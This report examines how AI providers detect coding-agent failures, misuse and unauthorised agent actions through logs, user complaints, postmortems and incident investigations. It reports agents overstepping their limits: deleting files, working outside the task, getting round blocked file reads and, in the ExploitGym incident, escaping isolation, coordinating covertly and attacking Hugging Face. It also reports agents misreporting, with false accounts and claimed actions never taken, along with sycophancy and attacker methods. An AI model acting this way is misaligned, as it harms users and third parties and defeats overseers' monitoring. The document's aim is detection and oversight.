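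The average interruption rate can rise without any change in the agent if experienced users, who interrupt more often, account for a larger share of turns. The average is 5.8% when they account for 20% of turns and 7.4% when they account for 60%. A provider that monitors this rate therefore has to compare users with similar experience.

The reasons for stopping are more informative than the number of stops. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by cause, and these were the most common:

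| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted Claude | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
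| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

About half of the interruptions (the first two reasons) suggest that something was going badly, though missing context may be the user's fault. A provider that counted every interruption as a failure would also count many sessions in which the user had what they needed.

On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Such questions are usually a good sign. If an agent stops asking for missing credentials while its tasks stay the same, it may be finding them some other way, possibly by acting outside its scope. But it could also be that users now supply the credentials at the start or that the product has changed. Anthropic cautions that a feature such as Plan Mode may affect how often Claude asks, and that Claude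 may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments.

A receiving service cannot observe any of these three measures directly. For example, a code host cannot distinguish an agent waiting for approval from one with nothing to do.

### Field, risk and reversibility

Anthropic had Claude rate a sample of just under a million tool calls from the public API. Nearly 50% belonged to software engineering, and no other field had more than a few per cent. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. About 8,000 calls (0.8%) appeared to take irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

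The figures on human involvement are probably too high. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it labeled a call as having no human involvement, but it sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none. The figures can also miss human involvement, because a customer may review an agent's work in its own systems, where Anthropic cannot see it. Even so, the share of calls with human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex ones. People find it harder to approve every step when a task has many steps.

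Claude also gave each call a risk score from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (substantial harm). Among the riskiest clusters, the one about disguised theft of API keys averaged 6.0 and one about retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4. Automatic cryptocurrency trading, which stood out for its autonomy, averaged 2.2, but a few disastrous trades among thousands of harmless ones would barely change that average. The study also dropped clusters with too few calls or customers, so a dangerous task that only two customers perform would not appear.

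These measures vary in how useful they are as signals. A customer-service agent that suddenly starts to make financial transactions may be running on a stolen account, or the customer may have launched a new product. A high risk score or an irreversible action indicates how much harm a mistake could do, not how likely a mistake is, so it is most useful for deciding which flags to examine first. A rise in the average risk score could come from new customers or from security tests.

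Changes in the share of each field are also hard to interpret, because the unit is a single tool call. A programming agent that edits a file 100 times counts 100 times as much as an agent that books one restaurant table. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found a similar effect in its data on API traffic. Claude Code splits work into many small requests, and the classifier labels each as a separate task. Programming's share of API traffic grew as programmers moved from the Claude website to Claude Code, but some of that growth came only from how the product divides work. Anthropic could correct for this only if it could join the calls into sessions.

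### Whether a session succeeded

None of the measures so far directly shows whether the agent did what its principal wanted. In a later study, Anthropic tried to measure this from the transcripts of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. One classifier labeled each session by whether the person had succeeded, partly succeeded, failed or never had a clear goal. Another looked for hard evidence of success, such as a matching commit, passing tests or explicit confirmation from the user. A session counted as a *verified success* only if the first classifier labeled it successful and the second found at least one piece of hard evidence.

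A third classifier rated the evidence of failure, and sessions in which that evidence was strong counted as having "hit trouble". The results depended heavily on how much the user seemed to know about the task. The following table leaves out sessions without a clear goal, and two of its rows (those without even partial success) show 100% minus the published rate of at least partial success:

| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
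|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% |
| Not even partial success, all sessions | 23% | 8–9% |
| Not even partial success, sessions that hit trouble | 40% | 19–20% |
| Failed with no code written, sessions that hit trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Trouble roughly doubles the chance that a session fails, so it is a useful signal for providers. It is not proof of failure, because most sessions with trouble don't fail, including 60% of those with a novice and about 80% of those with a more skilled user. Trouble that ends with no code written is a stronger sign that the user gave up, but it can also come from someone who only wanted advice and didn't get it, so it does not prove that the agent damaged anything.

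The doubling may overstate how well trouble predicts failure, because models rated the trouble and judged the outcome from the same transcript, and a series of error messages can influence both. The rating of the user has a similar problem, since it depends partly on whether the user corrects Claude or Claude corrects the user. The same person may look less competent in a session that goes badly.

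A lack of verified success is a much less reliable sign of failure. More than 90% of skilled users' sessions achieved at least partial success, yet about 70% were not verified successes. Managers had a slightly higher rate of verified success than software engineers, but Anthropic suggests that they may just be more likely to say when they got what they wanted. A new product feature that encourages people to confirm results could also raise the rate without any improvement in the work.

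Sessions counted as verified successes can also include serious failures. If the agent from the first section had deleted the check that caught a real fault, the test would have passed, the commit would have matched the request, and the classifiers could easily have counted the session as a verified success. Anthropic did not know whether people later used the code from these sessions or threw it away. It also left out sessions that run without a person interacting, which make up a substantial share of activity and are where a failure is most likely to go unnoticed.

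Some of the labels stand up to an independent check. Of the sessions that the classifier labelled as creating or changing code, more than 90% showed code changes in the line counts that the program records automatically. For success, the available check was a stronger model, which agreed with the classifiers on the majority of sessions. This is weaker evidence, because it only compares one model's judgment with another's and "the majority" could mean just over half.

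Success rates may also change because people change what they ask for. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, points out in *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) that people use an agent for tasks where they expect it to help, so transcripts leave out the tasks they kept for themselves. As agents improve, people may give them harder work, which could keep the success rate flat. In Anthropic's data, the estimated value of the average session rose by 27% in seven months.

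### Studies by other companies and outside researchers

Anthropic chose the measures and built the classifiers, and it also sells the product. Its conclusions include ones that suit a seller, for example that regulators should not require a person to approve every action. Those conclusions may still be right, but outsiders cannot check them against the sessions, which they cannot read.

Anthropic has begun to give outside researchers limited access to its usage data. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations, using Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. The researchers received only clusters and counts. They first tested their questions on WildChat, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude data, and nobody could read the conversations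 to find the cause. Anthropic withheld one set of results from the Oxford team because it suspected that a badly worded question had spoiled them.

The Stanford team found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning tasks that affect others or are hard to undo, in over half of the conversations. In the autonomy study, only 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible. Both findings can be correct, since the Stanford team studied whole conversations on the Claude website and used a wider definition, and a consequential task can consist of many harmless steps. But a provider would judge the risk very differently depending on which measure it chose.

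Anthropic removed or edited descriptions of how users got around its safeguards, which further limits what can be learned about misuse. The changes affected less than 5% of each study, but they concern the behaviour that another provider would most like to recognise.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) is a comparable study by OpenAI of its own coding agent, Codex. It also uses automated classifiers, so that researchers don't read the messages, and examines who adopts the agent, for which tasks and how intensively. It supports the view that providers can analyse agent use on a large scale, but adoption figures don't measure how often the agent fails. According to the paper, tool use is an imperfect sign that an agent is at work, because ordinary chats sometimes call tools and some agents call few.

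Researchers without access to a provider's logs have to use public data. *AgentLogs* (2026) collected sessions containing a total of more than 28 million tool calls from GitHub's cloud agent platform. The dataset shows in detail what agents did, but the text that started a session is often missing and there are no commits, so researchers often can't tell what somebody had asked for or what became of the result. The model is also unknown for a quarter of the sessions. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) studies 177,000 tools that developers have built for agents, rather than logs. This covers more than one provider, but a list of tools cannot show whether an agent used one well.

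*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) draws on 306 survey responses and 20 interviews with people who build agents. The paper found that agents in commercial use tend to be simple and supervised by people. Anthropic cites this finding, which fits the high share of human involvement in the API data. However, developers may overstate how closely they supervise their agents.

*SWE-chat* (2026), an open dataset of real coding sessions, had a model rate each session for success, and 87.5% scored 50 or higher. The researchers then read the 50 lowest-scoring sessions, which scored between 2 and 15. Most often, the user had interrupted before the agent produced anything useful, or the agent had done something unrelated to the request. Unrelated work is clearly a failure, but an interruption may be a failure or may mean that the user changed their mind. The most common type of user in the dataset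 kept a steady goal and corrected the agent's output in detail, so a correction is often just part of normal work.

*Wink* (2026) studies a system that detects when a coding agent has gone wrong and sends it new instructions. In a sample of runs that did not recover, the agent ignored the correction in 37%, ended the task too early in 22%, could not resolve merge conflicts in 11%, and misjudged its own state in 11%. Tools or the programming environment failed in the other 19%. An ignored correction could be a better signal than an error, because errors are frequent in sessions that end well. However, a provider can use this signal only if it sees both the instruction and what the agent did next, and most receiving services do not.

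*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from developers who chose to make their logs public. It counts a failure only when the developer corrects the agent in the conversation. If the developer quietly fixes a small error in the editor, the log does not show it, and the study notes that this happens more with some kinds of error than others. A provider that learns from corrections would underestimate the failures that users find easiest to fix themselves.

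## Failures found or missed through user reports

Users also report failures in places outside the session, such as GitHub issues and Reddit posts. A provider can learn from these reports about damage that is missing from its logs, because a person who lost a file usually knows it is gone. Two studies from 2026 pooled such reports across many agents. Several providers have also published postmortems of service problems, which let readers compare users' complaints with the provider's own measurements.

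### 290 reports of agents damaging or leaking files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, a public list of security flaws. The collection excludes duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action.

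The 290 reports consisted of 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits (somebody demonstrated a way to attack the agent) and 83 weaknesses (flaws that nobody had shown to cause harm). A provider that counted all of them as failures would get nearly twice the number with confirmed harm.

The researchers first labelled the causes and effects in 100 reports themselves. An AI agent then labelled all 290. The researchers compared its labels with their own for the first 100 reports and reviewed the rest by hand. Their description of the method gives no rate of agreement, and reviewers who can see a label may be inclined to accept it.

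The figures on harm cover the 207 incidents and exploits, minus those where the relevant fact was unknown:

- **Type of damage:** Agents overwrote files in 44% of cases, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets such as passwords in 17%.
- **The agent's reaction:** In 68% of cases the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. It recognised the damage and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account of events in 11%.
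- **The user's awareness:** 83% of users noticed at once and 10% noticed later. The other 8% had not noticed, and security researchers reported the problem instead.
- **Recovery:** 31% of cases were easy to reverse and 29% took considerable effort. In the remaining 40%, some or all of the loss was permanent.

The 83% is probably too high, because people who never notice a loss do not report it.

The causes overlap. The model contributed to the failure in 168 of the 290 reports, the user's review of the agent's actions in 105, and the harness (the program on the user's computer that carries out the model's tool calls) in 218. In 76 reports, the model pursued the wrong goal, for example by deleting files that the user wanted to archive. In 50, it acted outside the scope of the task. In 28, it lost an instruction when the harness shortened the record of a long session to make room. In 80 reports,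 the user had allowed the agent to act without approval.

### Complaints on Reddit

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) covered a broader range of problems in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They searched 163,487 posts by 82,951 users of eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, for *delegation failures*. In a delegation failure, an agent handles a task in a way its principal did not expect. The term includes out-of-scope actions but excludes general complaints, outages, and tasks that were too hard for the agent.

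The researchers drew up a first list of categories from 120 posts. A language model then searched samples of up to 10% of all posts for missing categories and added six, for a total of 23. Finally, a model classified every post and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of them (2.7%).

| Group | Share of failures | Most common category in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Use of time and resources | 29.0% | Running on without progress (15.4%) |
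| Not following instructions or plans | 26.8% | Ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%) |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reporting actions it never took (10.3%) |
| Misjudging its authority | 15.7% | Working outside the task (7.5%) |
| Social behaviour | 6.8% | Sounding more certain than it should (3.6%) |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | Single category |
| Passing a check without doing the work | 1.9% | Single category |

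To check the classifier, two researchers labelled 95 posts without seeing its answers. They agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Averaged over the categories, 95% of the classifier's labels were correct, and it found 66% of the failures the researchers had settled on.

The classifier may miss more than that in the full set. It had already found a failure in most of the 95 posts, and only 25 were a random sample. At a rate of 2.7%, 25 random posts would contain about one failure, too few to show how many posts the classifier misses entirely.

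The communities complained about different things. Complaints about runs that did not end were most prominent in two communities for people who run models on their own computers, perhaps because their hardware is less stable. Flattery and misrepresentation featured most in the community for Claude users. A provider that reads only its own product's forum will therefore get a skewed list of problems.

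The share of failures to follow instructions or plans also fell over time, from 31% to 21%, while the share of complaints about time and resources rose by about 0.6 percentage points a month. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models got better at following instructions, so people gave them larger tasks with more room for waste. But these are shares of a total, so one kind of complaint can take up a larger share just because another became rarer.

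### Which complaints a provider could find in its logs

Neither study tested whether a provider could detect these problems automatically. But many of the complaints describe a sequence of events that a provider could search for:

| Complaint | What a model provider could look for | What a receiving service might see |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs on without progress | The same tool call repeated with the same result | Identical requests, if the loop involves the service |
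| The agent gets round a block on reading a file | A refused read, then a shell command naming the same file | Nothing |
| The agent claims work it did not do | A final message about a test run, with no such run in the session | A pull request describing changes that are not in the code |
| The agent forgets an instruction | An instruction early in the session and a contrary action later | Nothing |
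| A script deletes files without saying so | Only the command and whatever it printed | Nothing |
| A malicious package copies a password | Only the command that ran the package | Use of the password from an unfamiliar place |

Each search would also produce false positives. For instance, an agent waiting for a long build may check the build's status 50 times and get the same answer each time.

The failures in the last two rows are the hardest for a model provider to detect, because the commands that cause them look harmless. Zhong and colleagues tested Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command had destructive side effects, such as a code formatter that also deleted the documentation. Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in the other. When run on a file system that listed every changed file after each command, it noticed and reversed the damage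 in eight tasks. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal, even when a deployment script deleted the source code.

The list of changed files goes to the model, so the model provider could record it too. Hidden deletions would then be visible in the provider's logs, though the provider would still have to work out whether anyone wanted the files deleted.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

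Mittal and colleagues excluded faults in the service itself, but complaints about such faults can be a provider's best warning that an update has gone wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such an update to a chat product, but a provider of agents could make the same mistake. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release a version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

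Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response.

Over the weekend of 26–27 April, users posted screenshots of ChatGPT applauding dangerous decisions, according to BusinessGhana's *Why ChatGPT became too sycophantic*. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

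One reason the trial misled OpenAI may be that it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added to the training signals. A model trained to win approval will tend to score well on a measure of approval. A provider that judges coding agents by whether users say they are satisfied could be misled in the same way, because an agent that falsely reports success may please the user until the fault appears.

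OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and decided that poor behaviour could block a release even if users' ratings were good. It also planned to give testers' impressions more weight and to let volunteers try some updates early. Most of these changes apply before a release, so they depend on someone testing for the right problem.

### Three bugs behind one decline in quality

In the summer of 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three separate bugs:

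| Bug | Start | Effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | Worse answers | From 4 September, complete on 18 September |
| A wrong setting corrupted the output | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| A fault in a compiler (software that translates code for the chips) | 25 or 26 August | The model sometimes could not choose the most likely next word | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another |

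The first complaints, in early August, looked like the usual variation in feedback. They became more frequent and persistent, and Anthropic opened an investigation in late August. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints rose sharply that day, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them to the change.

Its quality tests had not detected the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Averages would also have hidden it, because the routing bug initially affected only 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If 5% of answers were bad on the right servers and 15% on the wrong ones, the overall share of bad answers would rise only from 5% to 5.08%. Even in the worst hour, when the bug affected 16% of requests, it would reach only 6.6%. Comparing the two kinds of server would show that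 bad answers were three times as common on the wrong ones, much as Microsoft's comparison of crashing computers pointed to a faulty driver.

The effect on some users was much larger than the average. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Their later messages were then likely to go to the same server, so some people had a long run of poor answers while others noticed nothing, which made the complaints seem contradictory.

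Anthropic's privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read, especially if the user had not submitted them as feedback. Engineers could therefore use a report both as a warning and as a way to examine the session. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests, committed to running quality tests continuously on its live servers, and added a check for unexpected characters. It also promised better tools for investigating users' reports while protecting their privacy.

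### Complaints about coding agents

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding agent, Codex, in October 2025. According to *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), neither the team's own use nor its main product metrics showed a problem. The team improved the feedback command so that it could trace a reported session to the exact hardware that served it. It was soon sorting over 100 reports a day.

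It found several small causes rather than one large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. A bug that made the agent switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. When an edit failed, the agent sometimes deleted the file and created it again, so an interruption between the two steps could lose the file. A failed edit followed by a deletion and no new file is a precise signal that a provider can monitor.

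The investigation missed at least one bug. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, an account by the Codex user johnzfitch, describes a security feature that since 1 October had been removing certain settings from the programs Codex ran. On some computers, those programs then fell back on much slower methods, and one of his benchmarks took 11 times as long. The feature ran before most logging had started and gave no warning. He reported the cause in January 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day, more than three months after the bug first shipped.

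The closest agent counterpart to Anthropic's 2025 postmortem is Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, which again describes three overlapping causes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic reduced how much Claude Code reasoned by default, to make it faster. It reversed this on 7 April after users objected.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning if a session had once been idle for over an hour. The agent became forgetful and repetitive until a fix on 10 April.
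- On 16 April, it told the model to write shorter messages. This made its code worse, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Internal use and testing did not reproduce the problems at first. The memory bug had passed code reviews and automated tests, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. The instruction about shorter messages had passed weeks of testing, and a 3% drop in performance showed up only later, in a broader set of tests.

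The change to the default also shows how usage data can mislead. Most users kept the new setting even after Anthropic made the alternative more prominent, which might have looked like approval to someone who saw only the logs.

Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip maker AMD, analysed over 6,800 of her company's coding sessions, according to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*. Cases in which Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission rose from none in early March to about ten a day. She dated the decline from around February, before the first change that Anthropic identified, so the postmortem may not explain all of it. Her data suggests that a single client with enough sessions can detect a common fault from its own records.

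Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the public version of Claude Code. It also promised to test every change to the standing instructions more broadly and to release changes gradually if they might reduce quality. A gradual release also helps with monitoring, because users who don't yet have the change can be compared with those who do.

### Why reports do not show how common a failure is

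Public reports alone can't be used to calculate failure rates because they don't include how much each agent was used. The file-access study includes 97 reports about Claude Code and 37 about Cursor, another coding agent, but this does not show that Claude Code is more dangerous. Claude Code may have more users, or its users may be more likely to file public issues. Anthropic could calculate rates in its study of Claude Code logs because the study covered a known number of sessions.

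People are also more likely to report some failures than others. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users and showed each one descriptions of five categories of failure. The ranking of categories by how many people had experienced them had almost no correlation (0.03) with their ranking by frequency on Reddit. For example, 15 of the 17 people shown the category had seen an agent give in to the user against the evidence, but this made up only 1.4% of the failures on Reddit.

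User reports miss some failures partly because people don't recall them unprompted. Only 36 of the 73 respondents could recall a specific delegation failure before seeing the descriptions. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery, although 13 of the 16 people later asked about it said they had experienced it. The survey also doesn't show how often failures happen, since at most 17 people rated each category and they said only whether they had ever experienced it.

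Participants also expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. If they are right, user reports will tend to miss those failures. There is also a language gap because the Reddit study removed non-English posts. A stray Chinese character is obvious in an English answer but easy to overlook in a Chinese one, so English speakers may have been quicker to notice that bug.

The number of complaints can also change for reasons unrelated to quality. Fortune (2026) reported the backlash against Claude Code alongside changes to Anthropic's pricing that one analyst thought could triple costs for heavy users. People angry about the price may complain about mistakes they would otherwise have ignored.

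### Using reports and logs together

If a provider can link a user's report to its session, it can search the logs for similar sessions and estimate how many failures nobody reported.

Suppose users report 20 sessions in which an agent deleted the wrong files. The provider designs a search without using those 20, checks the results by hand, and confirms 200 cases, including 15 of the 20. The search therefore finds about 75% of cases, which suggests a total of about 267 (200 divided by 0.75). Users reported 20 of these, or about 7.5%. If the provider handled 10 million sessions in that period, the failure occurred in about 1 in 37,000.

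Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. It assumes that reported cases are no easier to find in the logs than unreported ones. A dramatic deletion is probably easier both for users to notice and to find in the logs, so the true total is likely higher than 267.

Logs can also help explain what users report. Codex users complained that tasks took much longer than expected. OpenAI measured response times and found that they had improved overall, but in a few of the reported sessions the agent was retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits. Those retries could explain at least some of the delay in those sessions.

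User reports can reveal errors in a provider's own flags. After complaints that Codex users were reaching their usage limits too quickly, OpenAI found that its systems for preventing abuse and fraud had wrongly restricted some accounts, according to an undated status notice. Those accounts would have appeared in the logs as suspected misuse.

Neither source helps much when the user notices nothing and the session looks normal, for example when a malicious package copies a password. The first evidence may then come from the service where someone uses the stolen password.

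## Investigations of misuse and of agents that exceeded their task

Investigators usually start from one alert, suspicious account or victim and look for everything connected with it, whereas log searches and user complaints start from a large number of sessions. Model providers have published threat reports about customers who misused a model and incident reports about agents that did something nobody had authorised. Both can provide evidence about signals, including who could see what, how long it took someone to notice, and which detail linked the related activity.

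### Three cases of misuse

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, three of which left very different traces.

Anthropic caught a group abusing AI that it calls GTG-20006 and links to Russian espionage. The group planned or carried out attacks on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries and drone manufacturers. It used AI to research targets, run the phishing and sort the stolen mail. A person stepped in mainly to adjust these workflows.

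Each service under attack saw only one piece of this, and each piece was something honest users also do. An email service saw a sign-in that followed a legitimate procedure, WhatsApp saw someone link another device to an account, and companies that run hotel Wi-Fi saw someone change a setting with an administrator's password.

Anthropic could see the steps together. In one pattern, agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware, and if so, rewrote it and checked again until nothing detected it. This pattern has few innocent explanations, but companies that test their clients' defences may do something similar with permission, so flagging it would still produce some false positives.

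The rewriting also limits what a provider can usefully tell others. A list of malicious files soon goes out of date if the attacker replaces each file once someone detects it. The cycle of checking and rewriting would stay useful as a signal for longer, but a service that receives the warning can't observe it. Microsoft described the same method of attacking hotel guests in July 2026, so at least that part of the operation was recognisable without Claude's records.

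The second case, GTG-50014, concerns suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. During their break-ins, they stole one victim's keys for AI services and used one of those keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

The company that issued the key would have seen those requests as coming from an established customer. The payment details and account history were presumably genuine, so linking accounts by payment card would have found nothing. Comparing the customer's activity with its own past, which Javadi and colleagues suggested in 2020, looks more promising, since few companies suddenly start to probe other companies' systems. But the provider would have to do this quickly. One affiliate went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems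 in about three hours. Another collected more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A weekly review would usually have found both attacks only after they ended.

Some receiving services could have noticed these criminals too. One operator used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps, an average of 180,000 per server, to search for passwords that developers had left in the code. The downloads came from several app stores, so no store saw all of them, but a store that counted downloads by server might still have noticed something unusual.

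The third case is about *distillation*, which means training one model on the answers of another. AI companies routinely distil their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from doing this to Claude. According to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) had described earlier campaigns by three other Chinese laboratories in February. The last row of this table follows from the other two:

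| | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax (reported in February 2026) | Attributed to Alibaba (May to July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges with Claude | Over 16 million | Over 151 million |
| Accounts that Anthropic calls fraudulent | About 24,000 | Over 3,500 |
| Exchanges per account | About 670 | About 43,000 |

The later campaign used each account about 65 times as heavily. Yet 43,000 exchanges per account over three months is only about 470 a day. If an exchange is one request and its reply, 12 typical Claude Code sessions of about 40 actions each would produce the same traffic, and a small team of programmers could easily run that many. The campaign's total traffic stands out more, reaching nearly 3 million exchanges on the busiest day, but a provider can attribute that total to one actor only after linking the accounts.

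Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing live conversations with their own customers to Claude and training on its replies. This method is harder to recognise. Grouping conversations by meaning, as Clio does, would help little because the questions come from ordinary users. An account might look odd because its requests keep changing in language, subject and style, but so would the account of any company that has built a public chatbot on Claude. The provider therefore also needs to know who holds the account.

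### Skill as a signal

Investigators used to infer something about an attacker from the skill the attack required, but Anthropic no longer considers this reliable. In November 2025, it described GTG-1002, a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used Claude to carry out attacks largely autonomously. By September 2026, it had found the same method among every type of attacker it investigated, including individuals, and anyone can download free software that does much of the same. Investigators can therefore infer little about who is behind an attack from the fact that it was autonomous.

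Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) reached a related conclusion from a larger set of cases in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched each account's actions to entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. The results cast doubt on whether an actor's technical sophistication, or the number of different techniques it uses, shows how dangerous it is.

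An automatic score that adds a point for each technique in the catalogue could rank a student's account above a thief's. A student working through a hacking course might try 30 techniques on practice machines, but a thief with a valid password needs only a few to copy a customer database.

A provider can't use the 832 accounts to decide which techniques to monitor instead. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) describes them as a subset of the accounts it banned, chosen because they had enough detail to match to the catalogue. An account that Anthropic banned after a few requests would seldom qualify, so the attackers in the set probably do more than a typical attacker.

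It also contains only banned accounts, with no legitimate security testers to compare them with, much as crash reports alone contain no successful runs.

### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

In all these cases, a person wanted the harm. In July 2026, however, agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets, without being told to. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, in which an agent must attack a given piece of software through a given flaw, so it was both the model provider and the principal. It wanted the agents to attack the test software and had tried to cut them off from the internet and from one another.

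METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with tasks that were impossible because the flaw they were given did not allow an attack. These agents looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. Roughly 1,200 agents used this message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

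OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the break-in to between 11 and 13 July. Agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from a single server process to administrator-level control across several groups of machines.

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble long before:

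| Date | What someone at OpenAI could see | What happened | Distance from 11 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Training and tests continued | 46 days before |
| 27 June | An alert about a scan of the internal network, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents | On-call staff decided that the test could continue | 14 days before |
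| 5 July | The package store had crashed, and agents had gained administrator-level control of it | OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed cyber tests on 7 July | 6 days before |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual requests from accounts connected with the package store | OpenAI began to stop the test about five and a half hours later | 8 days after |

None of these alerts was about the attack on Hugging Face. Even the one on 19 July came from a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI says played no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI discovered its role in that attack while investigating something else.

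Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the early signs as ones that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. That is fair, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response, but it is easier to say in hindsight. The signs before 11 July showed that agents were breaking out of their environment, but not that they would attack another company.

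### Signals in OpenAI's records

Records from many agents would have shown that they were communicating, whereas a single agent's odd entry in a package store looks like a mistake. According to METR, over 50 agents joined the main message board within a few hours and exchanged more than a thousand messages. OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately, so any sign that one was reacting to another was worth investigating. A provider's customers sometimes let their agents work together, so the same sign would be much weaker evidence of a problem in ordinary traffic.

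The agents also shared credentials. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board, where agents in later tests could use them. The next day, agents posted credentials for Hugging Face's own production systems. The same credential appearing in sessions with different tasks is a precise signal, and a provider can search for it without reading anybody's instructions. The search would have to exclude credentials that one customer legitimately gives to many of its agents.

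Pooled results also show which agents are likely to look for a way around the task. ExploitGym contains 898 tasks, and across many attempts no model had ever solved 198 of them. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from these 198. A task that nobody had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that somebody had. (The 198 unsolved tasks account for 93% of the total, and the other 700 for 7%.)

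Agents that reasoned for longer were also more likely to join the board. An agent working on one of these tasks cannot know that every other attempt has failed, but a provider with all the results can. Outside a benchmark, however, customers rarely give their agents identical tasks, so the provider would first have to decide which tasks are similar enough to compare.

The clearest signal was in the agents' reasoning. METR quotes agents that recognised the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. OpenAI was already monitoring the reasoning of its internal coding agents, but had done less of this in training and testing. It says its current monitoring system would have caught the early activity and alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

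That may well be true, but when OpenAI tried the system on the incident, it already knew what had happened and had improved its detection of this kind of behaviour. It does not report how many false alarms the system would have raised among the tens of thousands of other agents. Staff had also let the test continue after a real alert on 27 June, so they might have ignored another one.

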